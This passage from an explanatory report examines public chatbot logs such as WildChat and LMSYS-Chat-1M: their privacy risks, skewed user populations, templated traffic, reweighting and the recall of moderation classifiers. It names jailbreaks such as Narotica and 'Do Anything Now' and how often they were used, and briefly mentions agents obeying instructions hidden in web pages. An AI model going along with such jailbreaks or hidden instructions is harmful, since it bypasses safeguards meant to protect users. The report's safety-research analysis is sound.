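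The researchers then removed every message that the model flagged as stating the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They used the same model to guess each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For Pakistan, precision is the share of the model's "Pakistan" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of Pakistani donors whom the model correctly placed there. The formula is

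F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and low precision or recall pulls the score down. For Pakistan, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.53, so F1 was 0.69. The model was almost always right when it guessed Pakistan, but it missed nearly half of the Pakistani donors. To get one score for all countries, the researchers averaged the countries' F1 scores, giving more weight to countries with more donors. They did the same for gender and age.

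| Guess | Always choosing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model inferred country well and gender moderately well, though it correctly identified only half of the women. For age, it barely beat a much simpler program and correctly identified none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes. It tended to take technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. Correct guesses exposed some donors, while wrong guesses would have given others a false profile. A false profile can also do harm, for example if a company uses it to decide who sees a job advertisement.

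The country score may be higher than it would be on text cleaned the way WildChat's was. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities such as places and organisations, but in the methods section that step serves only to count disclosures. If the names of cities and local companies stayed in the text, they would have made the country much easier to guess. The language of a conversation also helped, since Portuguese pointed to Brazil.

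The country result hardly matters for WildChat, which already lists each user's country. It matters more for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which gives no location, although a model would usually have only one conversation to work with there.

For gender and age, the main difference between the donors' histories and WildChat is the amount of text. The donors' histories averaged roughly a thousand messages each, and the researchers excluded anyone with ten or fewer. WildChat's first release has about 13 turns per IP address. When the model settled on the right gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the history, the smallest portion the researchers tried. For an average donor, that is about 50 messages, around four times what WildChat holds for an average address. When the model settled on the right age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the history.

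A model would therefore probably do much worse on a typical WildChat user, especially at guessing age. But some of the small group of very heavy users have left as much text as the donors did. Their fiction may mislead the model, since a man can write hundreds of stories about teenage girls. Newer models may need less text than Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024.

Someone who already knows a user's state and occupation can narrow the search for that user by guessing their gender and age, though these guesses alone do not identify anyone. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* concludes that removing names is not enough to make conversations safe to share. It recommends controlled access, agreements that forbid identifying or profiling people, and repeated tests of what a model can infer from the cleaned text. LMSYS-Chat-1M's licence already forbids attempts to identify users.

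### Publishing summaries instead of conversations

A company can avoid many of these problems by keeping the conversations private and publishing only a summary. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

Clio first instructs a model to read each conversation and answer a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, without including private details. It converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or come from too few accounts. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private details. A final check deletes any group whose description still contains them. An analyst would see that some users wanted help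 interpreting dreams or modelling traffic, but not what any of them wrote.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no group whose description contained private information. Their definition of private information included anything that would point to a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

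These tests are encouraging, but they are not a guarantee. Differential privacy can set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data affects a published result. Tamkin and colleagues found this hard to apply to written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect protections together. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found that private details could still leak through all of its protections. Outside testers audited the system for Anthropic in 2026 and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues think the audit is inconclusive because it did not consider attackers among the outside researchers or their acquaintances.

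Even so, summaries expose much less than the published text does. Anyone can find private details in WildChat by searching it, without using an attack.

Anthropic states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations for general research. Tamkin and colleagues explain that, for safety work, the company switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. In one case, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation looked harmless, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

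The company also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Finding such errors requires the classifier's output on real conversations, which outsiders do not have for Claude.

With only the summaries, outsiders can't do most of the work that safety researchers do with WildChat. A group titled "unconstrained fictional roleplay" shows that people make such requests, but not the wording that got a model to answer, so outsiders can't test whether another model would refuse. They also can't reread the conversations to check whether the label was fair or whether the model that wrote the summary missed a joke.

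Summaries also omit rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A new jailbreak that only three people have tried would fall below the minimum group size and be left out of the published results, even though safety researchers would want to know about it before it spread.

Summaries can also leave out common uses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although it is common in WildChat, and suggests that the companies have little financial reason to be open about it. This criticism is less fair to the original Clio paper, which describes explicit role-play and fiction in a section on breaches of Anthropic's rules, but gives no overall figure for how common such content is.

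In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside institutions chose their own questions and designed studies of Claude's users with the same system, now called Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from the Claude website and app. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This was an improvement on reading company reports, and Anthropic also published the combined results.

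Anthropic still controlled what left its servers. It reviewed every group by hand before sharing the results and excluded business customers from the data. The partners also worked with WildChat during the pilot, and Anthropic paid their model costs for that work where necessary.

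## Whose conversations the logs contain

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain the conversations of people who happened to find a research chatbot, many of them unusually interested in AI. Neither team asked users for their age, gender or occupation. Researchers infer what they know about the users from where the chatbots appeared online, where the connections came from, and what people typed. Counting conversations also misrepresents the users, because a few people and some automated programs sent thousands of messages each.

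### How people found the chatbots

According to Zheng and colleagues, most visitors to the LMSYS website were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Someone testing a model may ask a riddle they already know the answer to, or type something offensive to see how it responds. *AI Fiction in the Wild* adds that the site's contest between anonymous models probably changed what people typed. Some of the jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore come from people who were curious whether they would work and had no use for the answers.

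Zhao and colleagues think most WildChat users had some connection to the IT industry, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face. People also posted the link in several Reddit forums, so their members are probably over-represented.

Anonymity may have drawn a different group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot without accounts attracts people who want conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that people could send forbidden requests through WildChat without risking an OpenAI ban on their own IP addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that the service also lacked the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account, so it would have suited anyone who wanted to try a jailbreak many times.

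These explanations are plausible, but nobody interviewed the users. OpenAI's moderation program flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Neither service required registration, so anonymity alone cannot explain the difference.

This selection helps safety researchers because the logs contain more harmful requests per thousand conversations than a typical sample would. For the same reason, the logs are a poor guide to how common such requests are among chatbot users in general.

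### Countries, languages and tasks

Based on IP addresses, 21.6% of WildChat's first release came from the United States, 15.6% from Russia, 10.0% from China and 4.6% from Hong Kong. The United Kingdom, Germany and France each accounted for between 3% and 4%, and Japan and Canada for just under 2% each. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, which together made up 30% of the release. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia was among the nine largest sources.

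WildChat also has a much smaller share of English turns than LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues ran a language detector on both datasets and counted the turns in each language.

| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Chinese | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| French | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| German | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | 14.7% | 11.3% |

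Zhao and colleagues sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations and used a classifier to label the first message of the English ones by type of task. It put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and explaining decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematical reasoning. Coding's share was small, although the team had warned that an audience from the IT industry might ask many coding questions. The writing category is broad and includes both polishing a cover letter and writing a vampire romance.

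LMSYS-Chat-1M has more programming than WildChat. Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 English conversations, removed very short and very long prompts, and used a program to sort the rest into 20 groups by meaning. GPT-4 then summarised 100 typical prompts from each group. Five of the groups were about coding and software, which the team reports made up most of the questions. Three more contained unsafe topics. Deng and colleagues plotted both datasets on one map, with similar conversations close together, and also found more creative writing in WildChat.

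### A few heavy users

WildChat's large share of writing comes partly from a small number of people. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared two samples of English conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, the most common task was writing stories. In their main sample of 5,000, which had only one conversation from each hashed IP address, the most common task was explaining something, followed by looking up information, writing code, editing text and, in fifth place, writing stories. The main sample also excluded prompts with copied openings, so heavy users may not explain all of the difference.

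*AI Fiction in the Wild* found the same pattern in the first release's 573,453 English conversations. Fiction accounted for 34% of them, but only 7.1% when the researchers kept one conversation per user. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The paper estimates that 10,082 users asked for fiction, so about 200 people produced over 156,000 conversations, or nearly 800 each.

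Among fiction users with at least two conversations, an average of 42% of a person's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats of another. The average was 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the ten most active. The most active user started nearly the same story, about a video game character going into labour, thousands of times over several months.

Jailbreaks have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,903 uses of Narotica, a jailbreak that tells the model to write explicit stories, but they came from only 211 users. The better-known "Do Anything Now" was used 2,337 times by 531 people. Narotica therefore ranks above it by number of conversations but below it by number of users.

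One person who sends the same prompt many times can heavily influence an estimate based on a log. Suppose a log has 1,000 conversations. One person sent the same story prompt in 600 of them, and the other 400 came from people who had one conversation each. A researcher gives all 1,000 prompts to a new model to estimate how often it answers harmfully. The estimate will be at least 60% if the model always answers the story prompt harmfully, and at most 40% if it never does.

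Statisticians describe this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give an equally reliable average. If person *i* has *n*ᵢ conversations and all of one person's conversations give the same result, the effective sample size is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )² / (*n*₁² + *n*₂² + … )

In the example, this is 1,000² / (600² + 400 × 1²), or about 2.8, so the average of the 1,000 conversations is no more reliable than an average of three independent conversations. Keeping one conversation per person would discard 599 conversations but make the estimate far more reliable, because the remaining 401 would be independent.

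Real users vary their prompts, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the effective sample size usually falls between this formula's result and the full count. Keeping one conversation per person also makes the estimate describe a typical user, which is useful for learning what people want from a chatbot. But a company measuring how much harmful text its chatbot produces needs to count all 600 story requests, because the chatbot would answer every one.

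### Scripts and templates

Zheng and colleagues found that two of their 20 groups in LMSYS-Chat-1M contained many prompts built on the same template, which they suspect someone used a script to submit in batches. They kept the repeated prompts so that the dataset would show what the site had received, but warned that the topic shares might not match real use.

Automated traffic is a much bigger problem in WildChat-4.8M. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) call a conversation "templated" if its first 500 characters match those of at least 99 others. They found 774 templates, which account for 39% of the public version, or about 1.25 million conversations. The ten most common account for over 15%.

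The largest set is "Blockman", with 200,698 conversations. Its prompts have the model play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. The second largest contains 145,547 requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an AI image generator. Other sets contain requests to describe films in Russian, judge whether a text is a job advertisement, or put recipe ingredients into a standard format. These look like the work of developers using the free chatbot as a component of their own software.

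Nine of the ten largest templates appear mainly in bursts after September 2024. During these bursts, the number of daily conversations and IP addresses rose enormously, while the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. The Midjourney prompts don't follow this pattern. Deng and colleagues had already noticed a separate cluster of them in the first release.

Hicke and Tomlinson tried removing the templated conversations. This cut the spikes by more than half, but the number of users remained abnormally high, probably because their strict definition excludes templates that vary near the beginning, so they ended their main analysis at September 2024. The first WildChat release stops in May 2024, so it doesn't include the worst of this traffic.

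They also used a filter to remove shared networks, such as a university's, where many people may appear under one address. It dropped any hashed IP address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations, the largest conversation count shared by at least ten addresses. The filter removed only 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset.

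A busy university network and one person who writes stories all day can both exceed the limit of 161 conversations, so the filter must also have removed some very heavy users, including any who had stayed at one address.

Whether automated traffic belongs in a sample depends on the research question. Many businesses send models thousands of requests from a fixed template, and a researcher studying how such systems fail might want these records. But they are misleading for anyone who wants to know what people ask a chatbot.

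### Comparison with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They studied people who used Copilot's English interface between April and September 2024. Their main sample of 11,905 users was chosen to include both people active on many days and people active on only one. Copilot's login details and cookies identified users more reliably than WildChat's hashed IP addresses do.

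The researchers had GPT-4o-mini assign each conversation one of thirty subjects. They classed users who used the chatbot on one to ten days as low activity and those who used it on 26 or more days as high activity.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
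| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even people who rarely used WildChat asked for far more stories and code than Copilot users did, and for much less help with holidays, shopping and household repairs. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the full lists of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.28 for low-activity Copilot users and 0.19 for high-activity ones. For users' purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, it was 0.34 and 0.26.

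Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents "power users", people who use chatbots often and for demanding tasks. That explains only part of why creative writing is more common in WildChat than in Copilot, because even Copilot's power users asked for it in just 6.4% of conversations, less than a third of WildChat's share. Free anonymous access and links on Reddit could account for some of the rest.

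The products also differ. Copilot is part of a search engine, and at the start of the study 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, compared with 32% in WildChat. Some Copilot users typed the name of a website just to reach it, which almost nobody did in WildChat. Comparing WildChat with another search engine's chatbot might show similar differences, even if WildChat's users were typical of people who visit a separate chatbot.

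The table omits sexual content, which made up 0.4% of conversations for low-activity WildChat users and 0.6% for low-activity Copilot users. The WildChat figure seems to conflict with everything else known about the dataset, probably because the toxicity filter had already removed most such conversations from the public version of WildChat-4.8M, which Hicke and Tomlinson used.

### Comparison with ordinary ChatGPT use

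ChatGPT itself is a better comparison for WildChat, since both run on OpenAI's models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, uses OpenAI's own records, unlike the 2026 study of donated histories with the same title. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and classified one message from each, without any person reading the messages.

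About 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice. Over the year to July 2025, requests for writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later.

The writing figure is well below WildChat's 61.9%, but the two categories cover different tasks. Chatterji and colleagues count editing, translation, summaries and fiction as writing, but they count coming up with creative ideas as practical guidance. They also sampled messages from anywhere in a conversation, while Zhao and colleagues used only the first message.

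Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, avoided much of this difficulty by applying OpenAI's categories to WildChat. In these categories, "doing" means asking for a finished product such as an email or a program, "asking" means seeking information or advice, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. They classified the 37,845 conversations from Australia in WildChat-4.8M and compared them with OpenAI Signals, the company's published figures on ChatGPT use worldwide.

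| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Topic: writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect something particular about how Australians use ChatGPT, though they caution that WildChat is not a representative sample. Their results for other countries suggest that WildChat itself is the more likely explanation. In samples of 8,000 conversations from other countries, work accounted for 53% in Canada, 51% in the United States, 41% in the United Kingdom and 84% in China, all above the worldwide figure for ChatGPT. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of work. Ma and colleagues describe work as including academic and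 technical activity, while Chatterji and colleagues asked only about work or employment.

The Australian data may also contain a lot of automated traffic. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role-play, stayed mostly below 10% until late 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people found more personal uses for the chatbot as they became familiar with it. But the rise came after the bursts of templated prompts began, and a classifier could easily label the Blockman prompts as small talk. Conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns, which would be surprisingly short if people had come to chat. The paper doesn't describe any filter for templated prompts, so automated traffic remains a possible explanation for the rise.

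Some of the people whose conversations were labelled as coming from Australia may not have been there. The label shows only where a connection appeared to come from, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Iran appear to be in Sydney. Persian accounted for 11.3% of these conversations, twice as much as Chinese, although far more people in Australia speak Chinese than Persian.

OpenAI's sample also has gaps. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who said they were under 18, anyone using ChatGPT without logging in, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. They also excluded deleted conversations, business accounts, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Some of the people safety researchers most want to study are therefore missing from the best description of ordinary use, and a few may have used WildChat instead.

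ChatGPT's user base also changed while researchers were collecting the logs. In the first few months after its launch in late 2022, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had dropped to 48%. Use had grown faster in low- and middle-income countries, few of which contributed much to WildChat's first release.

What a log contains depends on who its users are. In the 2026 *How People Use ChatGPT*, Brazilian men asked more about programming than Brazilian women did, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Nigerian women asked more about health than Nigerian men, by 2 to 11 points. In India, people aged 18 to 25 asked more about both programming and education than people over 35. A log made up mostly of young men would have too many coding questions and too few about health, even if each person behaved typically. Nobody can check this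 directly for WildChat, which doesn't record gender or age.

### Adjusting the logs by reweighting

Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups that are too small in it. They calculate a rate for each group, multiply it by the group's share of the population they care about, and add up the results:

estimated rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p* is the rate in a group and *W* is its share of that population. In another invented example, a researcher tests a model on 10,000 logged prompts and counts the harmful answers.

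| Group | Prompts in log | Harmful answers | Rate | Share of all users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Fiction | 4,000 | 120 | 3.0% | 5% |
| Everything else | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 85% |

The unadjusted rate is 135 out of 10,000, or 1.35%. Reweighting the same answers gives 0.10 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 3.0% + 0.85 × 0.5%, or about 0.6%, which makes the model look less than half as dangerous.

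The new estimate is less biased but also less precise, because 85% of its weight now rests on 1,000 prompts and five harmful answers. If that group had by chance produced ten harmful answers, the estimate would have risen to about 1.0%. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, as repeated conversations did earlier, so the 10,000 prompts now give about as much precision as 1,400 equally weighted ones.

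A researcher could reweight WildChat to match OpenAI's topic shares. Chatterji and colleagues published the instructions for their classifiers, along with labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. A researcher could also reweight WildChat by country or language, but LMSYS-Chat-1M records only language. Weighting either dataset by age, gender or occupation would require a model to guess these from the text, and such guesses are unreliable, especially for age.

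Reweighting cannot correct for groups that are missing from the log. If retired people make up a tenth of chatbot users but none of them found the Hugging Face page, the log contains no data for estimating their rate, which the formula requires. The researcher has to leave the group out or use another group's rate, which assumes that the two groups behave alike.

Reweighting can also mislead, though less obviously, when a group has only a few members in the logs. Suppose 20 retired people found the page. If they were retired engineers who read Reddit, giving them more weight would make the sample look balanced by age but tell the researcher little about other retired people. The same applies to topics. Someone who asks a public research chatbot about a rash has agreed to publication, but people with a more embarrassing condition may have closed the page at the consent notice. Giving health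 questions more weight would increase the share of questions about rashes without recovering any that those people would have asked.

### What the logs miss about use in 2026

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat's first release are both more than two years old. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but much of the traffic from its last ten months is automated rather than human.

Studies disagree about why chatbot use changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users mostly kept their habits, and that overall use changed because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use shifted away from work mainly because existing users changed what they did. Either way, an old log becomes less representative. Researchers need to recruit newer users if people keep their habits, but if existing users change, even a log that follows the same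 people needs regular updating.

Some current uses could not have appeared in the original logs. WildChat's first interface was a text box, and it stored only what the user typed and what the model wrote back. On ChatGPT, requests involving images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7% of messages in the year to July 2025. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to tools that edit code directly and to agents, which carry out a task over many steps.

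Unlike a chatbot log, an agent's record consists mostly of the model's actions and their results. A programmer in 2023 would paste a broken function into the chat and copy the answer back. With an agent, the programmer may type one sentence, and the model then opens files, runs commands, reads error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours.

Agents can also cause kinds of harm that chatbot logs do not capture. An agent might delete the wrong files during an innocent task, or obey an instruction hidden in a web page it was reading. The user makes no harmful request in either case, so a search of WildChat for harmful requests would find no examples, however carefully a researcher sampled or weighted the conversations.

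## Finding harmful conversations among millions of ordinary ones

Reading WildChat's first release at 30 seconds per conversation would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Researchers therefore run a moderation classifier over everything and look mainly at what it flags. This works fairly well for sexual content and open abuse, but badly for politely worded requests for help with a crime and for conversations in which the user's request is innocent but the chatbot's answer is harmful.

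### How the first filter works

A moderation classifier scores a message in each category, usually from 0 to 1, and flags it if any score passes a threshold. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation program and Detoxify, a free classifier, over WildChat. OpenAI's program outputs its own yes-or-no decision, while for Detoxify the team chose a threshold of 0.1 after some early trials.

A classifier with a low threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Since most messages are harmless, even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a million messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It will flag 8,000 harmful messages and 19,800 harmless ones, so its precision is only 29% despite a recall of 80%.

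The choice of threshold can change which classifier looks stricter. *sharetrawl* ran Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5 on conversations that people had shared by link. It also used OpenAI's program and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta.

| Log | Classifier | Threshold | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, users' messages | Detoxify | 0.1 | 8.12% |
| WildChat, users' messages | OpenAI's program | OpenAI's own | 6.05% |
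| *sharetrawl*, all messages | Detoxify | 0.5 | 1.69% |
| *sharetrawl*, all messages | OpenAI's program | OpenAI's own | 2.79% |
| *sharetrawl*, all messages | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.9 | 4.80% |

Detoxify flagged more than OpenAI's program in WildChat but less in *sharetrawl*. The higher threshold probably explains much of this reversal, though the conversations also differ, and OpenAI's program had scored only 57% of *sharetrawl*'s messages while the other two programs had scored 80%. A toxicity rate is hard to interpret without knowing which classifier and threshold produced it.

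Rates also depend on whether researchers count messages or conversations. According to the dataset card for *WildChat-4.8M*, a filter based on OpenAI's program and Detoxify keeps about a third of conversations out of the public version. In the first release, the two classifiers together flagged only about a tenth of users' messages. One flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, so the filter is more likely to remove long conversations. If a classifier flagged 5% of messages at random, it would flag 40% of ten-message conversations. The real effect is smaller because flagged messages cluster in the same conversations.

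According to the card for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, before releasing even the restricted version, the creators removed all 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's program had flagged for sexual content involving minors. This also removed any conversations flagged by mistake, and any such content the program missed is still in the dataset.

Comparisons between datasets are more reliable when researchers use the same classifier throughout. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on users' messages in several datasets. It flagged 6.05% of them in WildChat, far more than in any of the others. It flagged 0.53% in Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote for research, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where people chose which conversations to post. It flagged almost none in Dolly, which experts wrote.

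The flag rate for the chatbot's replies depends on the model as well as the users. In April and May 2023, WildChat had a higher rate of flagged replies than of flagged user messages. The rate for replies fell sharply after June, a drop that Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June.

### How much two classifiers disagree

Detoxify and OpenAI's program often flagged different user messages in WildChat. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of the messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, which is about 36% of the messages that either one flagged.

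Part of the reason is that the two programs use different categories. Detoxify flagged 2.80% of WildChat's messages as insults, while OpenAI's program flagged 0.70% as harassment, its nearest category. OpenAI's program flagged more messages as sexual, 5.93% compared with Detoxify's 4.81%.

Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. This suggests that each classifier misses many toxic messages that the other catches, and the team recommends using more than one.

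The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many harmful conversations both classifiers missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

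Here the classifiers play the part of the two catches. Let *A* be the share of messages that Detoxify flagged, *B* the share that OpenAI's program flagged, and *M* the share that both flagged. The estimated share of toxic messages is

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M* = 8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

By this estimate, about 2.7% of user messages were toxic messages that neither classifier caught. This is only an illustration, because WildChat doesn't meet the formula's assumptions.

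The method treats every flagged message as toxic. If a fifth of the messages flagged by only one classifier were false alarms, the estimate would drop from 13.2% to about 10.8%. Zhao and colleagues give no figure for false alarms, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

It also assumes that one classifier's chance of catching a message doesn't depend on whether the other caught it. But both catch crude sexual language easily and tend to miss polite requests, so they overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. Both are almost certain to miss a calm question about how to empty someone else's bank account, and no calculation based on the messages they catch can count requests like this.

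### Why most flagged messages are sexual

Nearly all the WildChat messages that OpenAI's program flagged were sexual, though the paper gives two different shares without explanation. The share is 88.51% of flagged user messages in the main text. In the appendix, sexual content makes up 5.93% of messages, which would be 98% of the 6.05% flagged. A random sample of 100 flagged messages would therefore include only about 2 to 12 that were not sexual.

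LMSYS-Chat-1M has a wider mix of flagged content. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as flagged if OpenAI's program had flagged any message in it, including the model's replies. That gave 54,427 flagged conversations, about 5% of the dataset. A conversation can fall into several categories.

| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% |
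| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% |

People using free, anonymous chatbots do ask for a lot of sexual content, but the choice of categories also affects what the program flags. None of the five categories specifically covers fraud, hacking, drug dealing or weapons. A request for help writing a convincing fake letter from a bank, for example, contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent, so the program has no category for it.

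OpenAI has since widened its list of categories. A table in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) includes an "illicit" category for advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts. Running the newer program over the old logs would probably find conversations about crimes that the 2023 labels missed. But the definition describes answers that give such advice, and it is less clear how well it covers users who only ask for it.

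A researcher who treats "flagged" as "harmful" will therefore collect mostly erotica. Much of it is fiction written by adults, which some companies forbid and others allow, and few people would consider it as harmful as help with poisoning someone. A random sample of flagged prompts would contain few examples of anything else for training a guard model. The filters also miss some sexual content, and explicit prompts remain in WildChat's "non-toxic" version.

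### What researchers found when they read the messages

To find out how much the classifiers miss, someone has to read messages the classifiers did not flag. Lin, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, did this for *ToxicChat*, using messages sent to Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and dropped those that were not in English or had fewer than three words. Four researchers labelled the messages themselves, partly because the messages might still contain personal details.

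The annotators began with 720 messages, agreed on how to label 96% of them, and found 7.22% toxic. They noticed that some users were trying to trick the chatbot with text that looked harmless, so they added a separate label for jailbreaks.

Labelling everything by hand would have taken too long, so the team used Perspective, a classifier built for online comments, to set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless. They chose a very low threshold, about 0.04, which would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages in the trial. In the first round, Perspective cleared 4,668 of 7,599 messages, and the researchers labelled the other 2,931, then later another 2,756. Two people saw each of these messages, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. They also used GPT-4 to check for toxic messages they had overlooked. The finished set has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic and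 1.75% are jailbreaks.

The team then tested existing classifiers on half the set. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the other half and tested it the same way.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Share of jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
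| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

Most of the messages OpenAI's program flagged were toxic, but it missed almost nine in ten toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of the toxic messages but also flagged a huge number of harmless ones. The researchers think the older classifiers did badly because they were trained on social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a request for a racist joke may contain no offensive words.

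Perspective did much worse in the test than in the trial, where it caught 47 of 48 toxic messages, because the test used a different threshold, the 0.7 that Perspective's website recommends. Toxic requests scored higher than most harmless ones, but far lower than a typical abusive comment. Anyone using such a classifier on chatbot logs should set the threshold on a sample of those logs and expect to read many false alarms.

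RoBERTa scored much better after training on ToxicChat, which supports using real conversations. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, though, because its training and test messages came from the same two weeks and were labelled by the same four people. The team also split the messages at random, so copies of one jailbreak could have ended up in both the training and test halves, which would make jailbreaks easier to catch. Giving the model Vicuna's reply as well as the user's message made almost no difference.

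The 11.7% recall of OpenAI's moderation program on ToxicChat can't be assumed to hold for all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The published figures imply that the program flagged about 1% of ToxicChat's messages, whereas it flagged 3.65% of English user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI updated the program during 2023, and the site's users may also have changed.

### The moderator that LMSYS trained

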